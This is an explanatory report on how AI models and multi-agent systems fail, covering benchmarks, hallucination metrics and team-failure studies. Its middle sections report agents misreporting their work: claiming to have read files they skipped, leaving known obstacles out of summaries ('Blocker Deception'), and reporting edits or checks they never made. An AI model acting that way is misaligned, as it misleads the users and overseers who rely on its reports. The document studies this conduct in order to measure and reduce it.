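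Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects including maths, law and literature. The survey did not name any model, so brand reputation could not affect the estimates.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. The exceptions were predictable enough that a small language model trained on the survey could rank a pair that changed people's expectations above one that didn't about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It predicted that people would revise their estimate in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, people were likely to change their expectations for a complex chemistry question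 if an AI system failed a basic question about colour, but a correct answer to the basic question made little difference.

Users can badly misjudge a language model if they assume that success on a hard question means success on easier ones. That assumption is sensible for people, who rarely manage a hard question if they fail an easy one. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it 100 arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. The same user sees the second model solve a multivariable problem, assumes that it can do all maths, and gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. It gets 200 of the 300 right. The more capable model has the higher error rate because the user gave it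 questions it could not answer.

Real models made similar mistakes. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly worked out how much of an extra dollar a household would spend, but got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. It also correctly tracked one football player's position as the team swapped places, but failed an almost identical puzzle. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

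Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models by combining the models' answers with the beliefs people would probably have formed about them. GPT-4 ranked first when users handed over any question they believed it had a better than 50% chance of getting right, but last, behind much smaller models, when they required 99%. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence in high-stakes situations.

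That ranking depends on tiny differences. At the 99% setting, scores based on 500 sampled pairs of questions ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for a small model called Alpaca. A score at this setting is roughly people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. For all eight models, people would therefore have estimated about a 60% chance of success on questions that the model failed. This is stronger evidence that people expected too much of every model than that they expected too much of GPT-4 in particular. People in the study had only one answer to judge from, so regular users may do better.

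### Hard tasks done well, easy tasks done badly

Keeping to easy tasks may not protect users from errors. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024), by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, reports that questions people found easy were generally easier for the several families of models tested too. But for the larger models with more training to follow instructions, there was no level of difficulty at which either the models made no errors or people could be counted on to spot them. Earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer.

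In AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert said that checking by users would not solve the problem, because people rely on the models too much and fail to recognise wrong results. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from late-2024 models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe these examples as anecdotal, so the collection shows that the errors persisted but not how common they were.

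Models have improved enormously since then, but they are still uneven. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgment, although he reports that most user feedback was also negative. Agents' results on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects were similarly uneven.

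An upgrade can also change where a system fails. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released alongside Astra, scored two points higher than its predecessor on the firm's overall index but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software. The firm attributes the drop to Sol being more likely to leave out key facts. A programmer who had spent months learning what the old model did well would have had good reason to trust Sol with such questions, even though it was worse at them.

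### What confident wording does to users' beliefs

Users can also look for signs of doubt in the answer itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by showing people language models' answers with explanations and asking how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the explanations the models normally gave. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

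The researchers then changed the explanations to express more or less certainty, depending on the probability the model had internally assigned to its answer. People's estimates became more realistic, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedging can therefore help users if it appears on the answers most likely to be wrong.

Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right and hedges on 20 of the 100. If it hedges at random, about four of the hedged answers and 16 of the 80 confident ones will be wrong. The confident answers are then wrong 20% of the time, the same rate as if the assistant had never hedged. But if 15 of the 20 hedged answers are wrong, only five of the confident ones are, and their error rate falls to about 6%.

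Current agents are often closer to the random case, as most were in the Princeton tests at the mock airline desk. Rewording such an agent's answers to match its confidence would make it sound more honest but would not help a traveller decide which booking to check. Asking for a longer explanation could make a wrong answer more convincing.

### What the "hallucination rate" measures

An assistant can also decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark that tests how often models do this when they lack the knowledge. It asks factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer:

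wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

Leading models' rates differed widely in autumn 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon (at high effort) and Gemini 4 Carbon (at medium effort) had the lowest, at 4%. In November, Artificial Analysis measured 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong, because correct answers don't enter the calculation at all. Two invented models show how much this matters:

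| Out of 1,000 questions | Knows a lot, guesses often | Knows little, guesses rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 200 |
| Wrong | 120 | 80 |
| Not attempted | 80 | 720 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 12% | 8% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 13% | 29% |

The model with the much lower hallucination rate is wrong more than twice as often when it does answer. The last row is the most useful for someone deciding whether to believe an answer they already have. The hallucination rate is more useful for predicting how a model will respond when a question is beyond its knowledge.

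Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 resembles the first invented model. It has the benchmark's highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 got about 12% of questions wrong. The other 9% or so were partly correct or not attempted. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 out of 21, or about 57%, although rounding in the published figures could shift this by several points. That is nearly as high as Astra's rate, but Fable 5.2 is wrong on only about one question in eight.

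Very small models can do well on the hallucination rate for the opposite reason. A model that declined every question would score 0%, but it would be useless. LFM3-1.7B had the next-lowest rate after the two Gemini models, at 8%. On the version of the benchmark in use in September, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate of all, 1%, for another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

The rate can change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is not directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 51%, because the firm removed questions that had become too easy from the benchmark between the two results.

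Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for other measurements. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, while a version archived a few hours later gave 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Neither figure contradicts the 51% from Artificial Analysis, because a rate based on all answers, or on easier questions, will be far lower. Buyers comparing such figures need to know what each one is a percentage of.

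AA-Omniscience also tests a model's memory. An assistant that can search the web may find a fact missing from the model's memory, though it may also find wrong information. The benchmark's questions have definite answers, whereas an agent on a longer job has to judge whether the job is finished.

### When an agent does not report a failure

An agent can fail at part of a job and still send back a report that makes the job look complete. Such silent failures are especially hard for users to foresee because users often see only the report.

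*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a test in which 12 leading agents reviewed collections of code or documents in five scenarios. The researchers compared each agent's final report with the log of what it had done. In two-thirds of runs, the agent did not open some of the files it was supposed to review. In about four out of five of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Roughly half of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report.

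The researchers had hidden defects in the material, and runs in which the agent skipped files and sent a misleading report missed them almost twice as often as runs in which it opened every file. Every model tested sent some misleading reports. The problem may be larger than the test suggests, because an agent can open a file without reading it properly. However, large reviews give an agent an unusual number of chances to skip something, so the figures may not apply to a small task such as changing a flight.

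OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a similar weakness in the company's newest models. The two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Someone who asks for a summary of five quarterly reports could receive a confident summary of four, with no sign that the fifth was missing.

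OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a separate section called "Blocker Deception". The company's overview, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), refers to "known obstacles", which suggests that the models had the information and left it out of their reports. The effect on the user is the same whether the cause is deception, carelessness or training that rewards a neat summary.

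The finding is surprising because GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. Both results can be true, since an agent can complete a task without crossing any boundaries or tampering with the scoring software, then write an incomplete report. Users may also generalise too far from a good record on one kind of honesty.

OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Because these instructions are part of the scaffold, a company that runs the same model in its own software would have to write and test similar ones itself.

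### What would make failures easier to foresee

Agents would be easier to predict if they declined more of the tasks they were likely to get wrong, but one obstacle is how developers score them. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, it pointed out that tests that give credit for correct answers without penalizing wrong ones reward models for attempting every question. If a correct answer earns one point, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

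AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so the same guess loses 0.6 points on average. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%. More generally, if a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds α/(1 + α). In a pub quiz, α might be 1. For a medicine dose, α could easily be 99, so the chance of being right would have to exceed 99%. A model trained to maximize this net score would still guess far too often for someone looking up a dose.

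The right threshold therefore depends on the task, and a general-purpose assistant often can't tell how serious a mistake would be. Users can help by telling it. They can also ask for no answer rather than an uncertain one, although this works only to the extent that the model can recognise its own errors. Gemini's 4% shows that a leading model can decline to answer most factual questions it would otherwise get wrong. Nothing comparable exists yet for long tasks, where an agent may be halfway through before it discovers that it lacks a file or a permission.

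For those tasks, users would get more help from an honest status report of what the agent completed, what it skipped and what stopped it. Software can write part of this report, because the scaffold already records every tool call. For example, it can compare the files the user supplied with the files the agent opened, much as OverclaimBench did after each run. An automatic note that the agent opened 31 of 40 files would be reliable even when the agent's own summary was not, though it could not show whether the agent had understood the files it opened.

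Users also need to know what a system can and can't do. Vafa and colleagues suggest designing interfaces that help people see where a model performs well. For example, a travel assistant could display a notice that it only handles changes on a single airline. The company would have to base this notice on tests of that kind of trip, because success on trips that look harder is weak evidence. It would also have to repeat the tests after an update like the one to GPT-6.2 Sol.

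## How do teams of agents fail?

In one test, a phone agent had access to the username format that a login required but did not pass it to the supervisor agent, which held the user's account details. The supervisor did not ask for it either, so the logins kept failing and the team never finished the task.

The test took place in AppWorld, a set of mock everyday apps, with a specialist agent for each app. It is one of 1,642 runs that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Teams make many of the same mistakes as single agents, but in a team, other agents can also build on one agent's mistake.

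### How the Berkeley researchers classified failures

The runs came from seven open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. Two imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester, while others have a lead agent that gives work to specialists. The tasks included programming, maths and general research questions.

The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Each system was tested on different tasks, so the figures can't be used to rank them. The figures come from benchmarks, but *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites them as failure rates "in production".

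Six experts read the logs of 150 runs to find out what had gone wrong, without starting from a list of expected failures. The logs averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. They described the problems they saw, then compared and merged their descriptions into a draft list of failure modes, continuing until further reading turned up nothing new.

Three annotators then tested the list in three rounds. In each round, they independently labelled a different set of five runs, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The final list had 14 failure modes. When annotators applied it to two systems that had not been used to develop it, their agreement was 0.79.

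OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. In a test on runs the human experts had already labelled, its agreement with them was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures they had marked, but they had not marked about one in six of the failures it reported. The shares below are therefore estimates.

These models were from 2024 and early 2025, with a few older ones. GPT-4o was the most common, and 200 of the runs used a small CodeLlama model from 2023.

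### The most common failures

| Category | Share of all failures | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), breaking the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against the agent's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for missing information (6.8%) |
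| Verification | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Some of these failures are easy to see in the logs. In one run, an agent correctly explained that a maths problem about ribbon lacked the information needed to solve it, but its partner kept telling it to continue. In another, a team had to work out how much a man had spent at a market. It found the right answer, $4,500, but then calculated how much money he had left and gave that as the final answer.

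Withholding information, as the phone agent did, made up only 0.85% of failures. Most of the common failure modes do not require a team, since a single agent can also repeat steps, ignore instructions or stop too early. Only three of the 14 modes clearly involve teamwork: withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and departing from an assigned role. Together they account for about 4% of failures, or 11% if every failure to ask for missing information is included.

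Working in a team may still make the other failures more frequent, as when the ribbon agent's partner kept it from stopping. The study did not label single-agent runs of the same tasks, so it cannot show how large that effect is.

### How one agent's error becomes the team's

An error can spread when one agent treats another's report as fact. During a software repair, an agent that was supposed to run a test returned output that it called "just an example". The planning agent thanked it for running the test and proceeded as if the code had passed. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of spread a cascading reliability failure. In another repair, an agent reported an edit it had not made, but another agent ran a real test, which failed and exposed the mistake.

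False reports are harder to catch if agents cannot see each other's work. For *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of coding agents add two features to the same program. Each agent worked in its own copy and could message its partner, but could not open the partner's files. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had. When the researchers merged the two copies, the check was missing, and the partner had already relied on it.

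The researchers read 50 failed runs to find out why they failed. In 42%, an agent had clearly announced its work but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, and in 26% communication failed, for example because a question went unanswered. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a pair in which one agent warned that a planned change would conflict with its own. The other replied that it would add the complete section, and overwrote the first agent's code.

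Messages helped the pairs avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly raise the success rate. One pair agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, and the program failed even though the two halves fitted together.

#### Agreement that confirms nothing

Agreement between agents is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose three agents each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only 0.8% of questions. If they share a model and all its blind spots, they could all be wrong on the same 20%. Reid and colleagues call such shared weaknesses "monoculture collapse". They use "conformity bias" for a different problem, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently.

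In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had teams of open models answer questions, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In the first round, most errors were individual mistakes in reasoning or in understanding the question. Problems with group agreement increased in the second round, after the agents had seen one another's answers.

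Debate among agents preserved right answers much more reliably than it corrected wrong ones. A majority that started right stayed right about 91% of the time, while one that started wrong stayed wrong about 66% of the time. Agents with a correct minority answer were overruled more than twice as often as they changed the result. Agents also grew more confident during the debates, even when they were wrong.

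The researchers classified the errors in 3,211 failed debates and compared them with those in 500 successful ones. For this comparison, a model labelled the errors without being told how each debate had ended.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Sticking to a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, so the difference seems to be whether the team corrected them. However, the labelling model may have been more likely to label an agreement premature when the answer looked wrong. The study's finding that 94.9% of failed debates involved a failure to recover is weaker evidence, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover.

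After agreeing too early, agents were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result as in comparable debates, and 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction. Pitre and colleagues note that this sequence does not prove that early agreement caused the later errors.

#### Checks that miss the error

Many teams include an agent that checks the work, but it can check the wrong thing. One team in the Berkeley study wrote a chess program that passed review because the code compiled. The program was unusable, and no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. Many checking agents in the study looked only for superficial problems, such as leftover "to do" notes, even when instructed to check thoroughly.

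A checker can also look at the right thing and still reach the wrong conclusion. In one maths problem, a painter has 12 rooms to paint at seven hours each and has finished five. An agent that had answered 14 hours reviewed a colleague's correct answer of 49. It objected that the calculation should be 84 − 35 = 49, not 84 − (7 × 5) = 49, although 7 × 5 is 35. It rated its confidence in this review at 10 out of 10 and kept its own answer.

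Asking agents to redo the work can help. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, split 32 kinds of puzzle between two agents so that neither had enough information to solve them alone. Pairs that failed were more likely to:

- state facts that neither agent had received
- leave out questions to their partner
- skip combining the two sets of information
- accept an answer without working it out again

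Instructions addressing all four habits recovered about 38% of the performance lost by splitting the puzzles. Removing the instruction to work the answer out again reduced the recovery to about 10%, a larger drop than removing any of the other three.

### Which failures remain with stronger models?

Stronger models remember the task better and act on their own reasoning more often, but they still check their work badly. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (2026), Sebin, Jha and colleagues applied the 14 modes to 310 runs in which an agent investigated faults in computer systems. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three models, averaged 2.6 failure modes per failed run, compared with 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini never lost track of the earlier conversation, while GPT-OSS did in 24% of runs. Gemini's actions contradicted its reasoning in 31% of runs, compared with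 94% for GPT-OSS.

Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure across all three models. Gemini often found the right signs of a fault but stopped before confirming its conclusion. These runs used one agent, so they provide little evidence about teamwork, but they do confirm that much of the Berkeley list applies equally to agents working alone.

Coordination problems also persist in stronger models. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, the weakest of 11 models lost about half their performance when two copies had to share information. The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, but it still affected models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both also broke promises and missed their partners' plans in *CooperBench*.

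Pitre and colleagues' study is from October 2026, but its agents ran on open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The study is therefore better evidence of how debates go wrong than of how the best current models perform. None of these studies tested models as new as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Is the fault in the organisation or the models?

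Teams of agents fail both because of how they are organised and because of the limitations of their models, and the evidence does not support blaming most failures on organisation alone. Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from a team's organisation, and they expect that better models will not be enough to fix them. They point out that human organisations full of capable people can also fail catastrophically if their structure is flawed.

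Their main evidence is a repair to ChatDev, one of the simulated software companies. Its product chief sometimes ended discussions before the chief executive had agreed. The researchers rewrote the roles so that only senior agents could close a discussion, and told the tester to look for unusual cases. With the same model, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. In a separate change, they had the team keep revising its work until the technology chief confirmed that it had dealt with every review, up to a maximum number of rounds. That version reached 40.6%.

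The test had only 32 tasks, so the scores correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes. Differences that small could be due to chance. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the same changes added only 0.7 and 1.9 points. When similar changes were made to a maths team, better instructions helped with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but a new division of roles made a significant difference only with GPT-4o.

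Cemri and colleagues consider such repairs insufficient because they work inconsistently and leave many failures in place. Even the best version of ChatDev failed on 19 of the 32 programs, which included simple ones such as a body-mass calculator. They call for more fundamental changes to verification, communication and memory, and for agents that act only when their confidence is high enough. They also think models may need training to work out what information other agents need, so they do not attribute every failure to how the agents are organised.

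Later papers state the claim more strongly. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that 79% of the failures originated in specification and coordination, not in the models. *ToMAS* (2026) also attributes most of them to such defects, although it notes that misalignment between agents persists even when roles are clearer. The system design and misalignment categories do add up to about 77% of failures in the Berkeley study, but the labels describe what went wrong without identifying the cause. If an agent ignores a clear requirement, that counts as a system design failure, even if a better model would have followed the requirement.

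Data in the Berkeley study's appendix allow a more direct test. Two open models each attempted 100 programming tasks in both ChatDev and MetaGPT, another simulated software company. Adding up the failures in each set of runs gives these totals:

| Framework | Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion parameters) | CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 293 | 801 |
| MetaGPT | 213 | 580 |

The number of failures differed by a factor of 2.7 between models and 1.4 between frameworks. The two models differ greatly in ability, so a more closely matched pair would probably show a smaller effect. The framework strongly affected the kind of failure. With Qwen, agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 ChatDev runs but only three MetaGPT runs. Missing or incomplete checks were more common in MetaGPT, with 51 cases compared with 16 in ChatDev.

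Two newer experiments found little overall benefit from reorganising a team. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of coordinating forecasts on 100 questions, using the same model (Claude Opus 4.6) and the same information throughout. No two arrangements differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, though a test of this size could miss a real effect. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, assigning roles or adding a hierarchy did not detectably reduce the overall failure rate. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required facts from several documents. A team may therefore fail because it lacks information, whatever its model or structure.

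*CooperBench* found that better prompts helped only slightly, and it suggests that models need training in cooperation. But its experiment also shows how a team's setup can make a model's mistake worse. One agent reported a missing check as finished, and its partner could not catch the mistake because the experiment gave each agent a separate copy of the program.

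## When does adding agents help, and when does it hurt?

Adding agents helps most when a job splits into parts that agents can do separately, or is too long for one agent to keep track of. It usually hurts when every step depends on the one before. When several agents discuss the same question, most of the benefit comes from having several attempts at it, which a single model can make without any discussion.

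### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. Agents in independent teams had no contact with each other, centralised teams had a lead agent, decentralised teams used debate, and hybrid teams had a lead agent but also allowed some direct messages between the other agents. The study used nine models, but Anthropic withdrew one before the last two benchmarks, leaving 260 combinations of model, setup and benchmark.

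All the arrangements had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget. Each team member was therefore allowed fewer steps than an agent working alone, and a team could not score higher just by doing more work. The table gives average success rates across the models.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
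| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Relative changes ranged from +80.8% on financial analysis to −70.0% on planning, and averaged −0.3% over all teams and benchmarks. Knowing only that a product uses several agents is therefore almost no help. The figures for software repairs and command-line tasks are the least certain, because each combination attempted only 20 of them.

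The logs contain a likely reason why results differed so much between financial analysis and planning. In one financial task, one agent read news and regulatory information, another searched company filings and a third looked at operations, then the lead agent combined their findings. A single agent had to go through the same sources one by one and covered none of them in depth. In a Minecraft planning task, a single agent built a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful, and exchanging messages used up effort needed for the task.

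### Do strong agents need help?

Kim and colleagues also found that teams rarely helped once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. This rule correctly predicted the effect of a team in 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line benchmarks. By this rule, GPT-6 Astra would gain little from teammates on ShellBench's household chores, since it already completes 62.5% of them.

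But the rule has exceptions. Decentralised teams did slightly better on the office tasks, where single agents already scored 62.9%, and centralised teams did worse on the command-line tasks, where single agents scored only 34.4%. The statistical effect behind the 45% figure also stopped being significant when the researchers corrected for testing many factors, or accounted for all the results coming from just six benchmarks. The study's journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems about right. Part of the effect arises simply because an agent that already succeeds most of the time has less room to improve.

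In the study, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams, whose lead agent can catch mistakes before they reach the final result. These figures are estimates from the logs of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. By the study's other measure, which compares the share of tasks that fail, the increase was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

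Error amplification by itself was not a significant predictor of success (p = 0.658) once the analysis included other features of the team and the task. It seemed to matter more on tasks that single agents do well. The figures are a reason for someone or something to check the work, but a buyer can't use them to predict how often a team will fail.

Kim and colleagues combined their measurements into a formula that predicts success rates. It explained about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little.

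The full formula was better at choosing between arrangements, and picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases. But those cases came from the same six benchmarks. When the researchers left out a whole benchmark, the formula had trouble predicting success rates on it, and a company's new kind of task would also be missing from the formula's data. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest.

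### Is it the discussion or the extra attempts?

A debate among five agents over three rounds takes 15 model calls. If the debate beats a single call, the discussion may have helped, or the extra attempts alone may have been enough. A fairer test also gives the single model more attempts. The simplest way to use them is self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and taking the most common one.

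Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies, five of which had compared teams of agents with both a single answer and repeated sampling. Teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did no better than repeated sampling. Most of those 53 gains over the single answer were weak to begin with, and only 15 were clearly larger than chance would explain.

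The other 70 gains survived, but discussion may not have caused them, because the teams may still have used more computing than the repeated samples did. The figure of 53 out of 123 is not an estimate of how often published gains are false, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and the selection was not random.

A study in the audit, by Choi and colleagues, shows the problem most clearly. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%. The most common of the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion lowered accuracy by about three points.

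Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, came to the opposite conclusion. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many subjects. They also included a design called mixture-of-agents, in which several agents propose answers, others read the proposals and write improved ones, and a final agent combines the results. With up to about 20 times the computing of a single answer, the best scores were:

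- 64.3% for a single answer
- 68.7% for self-consistency with ten samples
- 70.0% for a debate among four agents
- 71.4% for mixture-of-agents

These leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points over self-consistency are small. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly three points, although comparing methods on the same questions is more precise. The researchers also picked the best of many configurations after seeing the results, which tends to inflate the scores of methods with more settings to adjust. However, self-consistency stopped improving at around ten samples, while mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size they tried.

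Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar experiment with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 250 questions from the same benchmark. Debate scored about the same as self-consistency when both used the same number of tokens (56.7% against 58.1%), and mixture-of-agents scored about seven points lower. Model size could explain the disagreement between the studies, since an agent needs some skill to combine other agents' answers well. The studies also measured compute differently. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted every token, including those the agents read, while Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time. Models read text much faster than they write it, so measuring time favors designs in which agents read each other's work.

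The dispute is therefore over whether adding agents raises or lowers accuracy by a few points, at least on questions that every agent can read in full. One result from the smaller experiment suggests that the content of the agents' messages may matter little. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the messages with text about unrelated questions, accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 55.0%.

### Why voting stops helping

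Voting has the same weakness as agreement between agents, because it corrects a mistake only if the other attempts don't repeat it. Attempts by the same model often make the same mistake, for instance because the question contains a misleading phrase or the model has learned something false.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use a simple formula for shared errors. With probability ρ, all the attempts at a question succeed or fail together. Otherwise they are independent. If ε is the error rate of one attempt, then the error rate of a vote among N attempts is:

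ρε + (1 − ρ) × (the chance that most of N independent attempts are wrong)

More votes shrink only the term after the plus sign, so the error rate can never fall below ρε. The table shows the results for a model that is wrong 20% of the time, with ρ at 0 and at 0.5.

| Attempts | Error rate if no errors are shared | Error rate if ρ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.6% |
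| No limit | 0% | 10% |

Real errors rarely follow such a neat pattern. A model's chance of error ranges from slight on some questions to near certain on others, and the effect of voting depends on how many questions it gets wrong more often than not. If the model has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority vote among eleven independent attempts raises that to 92%. If it has only a 40% chance, the same vote lowers it to 25%. Voting makes the answers more consistent in both cases, but in the second case the answer it settles on is usually wrong. Voting is less likely to hurt on open-ended questions, because wrong answers may split the vote and let a correct minority win.

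Debate can turn independent errors into shared ones. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions after debating, while five separate attempts by the same model gave the same wrong answer to only 2.4%. This makes failures harder to foresee, since a user who sees five agents agree will naturally take it as a good sign. Disagreement before a debate can show which answers need checking, but the debate may remove that disagreement without correcting the mistake.

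So far, there is only weak evidence that combining different models helps. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two small models from different developers, their errors overlapped less, but voting improved by only 0.3 points. Adding a weaker model also brings in a higher error rate, though its mistakes may be different. When Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research, centralised teams scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Decentralised teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

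Voting also works only on things that can be compared before they take effect. A program could count flight recommendations from eleven agents, but if each agent booked a flight before the count, the traveller would have eleven tickets.

### Can a team know more than one agent?

Agents can divide a job or each attempt all of it. Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that dividing it should not help if the total amount of thinking stays the same.

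Imagine that one agent reads a set of documents while another reads only a colleague's summary of them. The summary can't contain more information about the answer than the documents did. The agent with the documents could also write the same summary and answer from that, so its lowest possible error rate is at least as good. In information theory this is called the data processing inequality:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

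Here Y is the correct answer, C is everything the single agent can read, M is the messages the agents send each other, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies to a single agent that has access to all the information and makes perfect use of everything it reads. It doesn't cover a team that can search more sources than one agent has time for.

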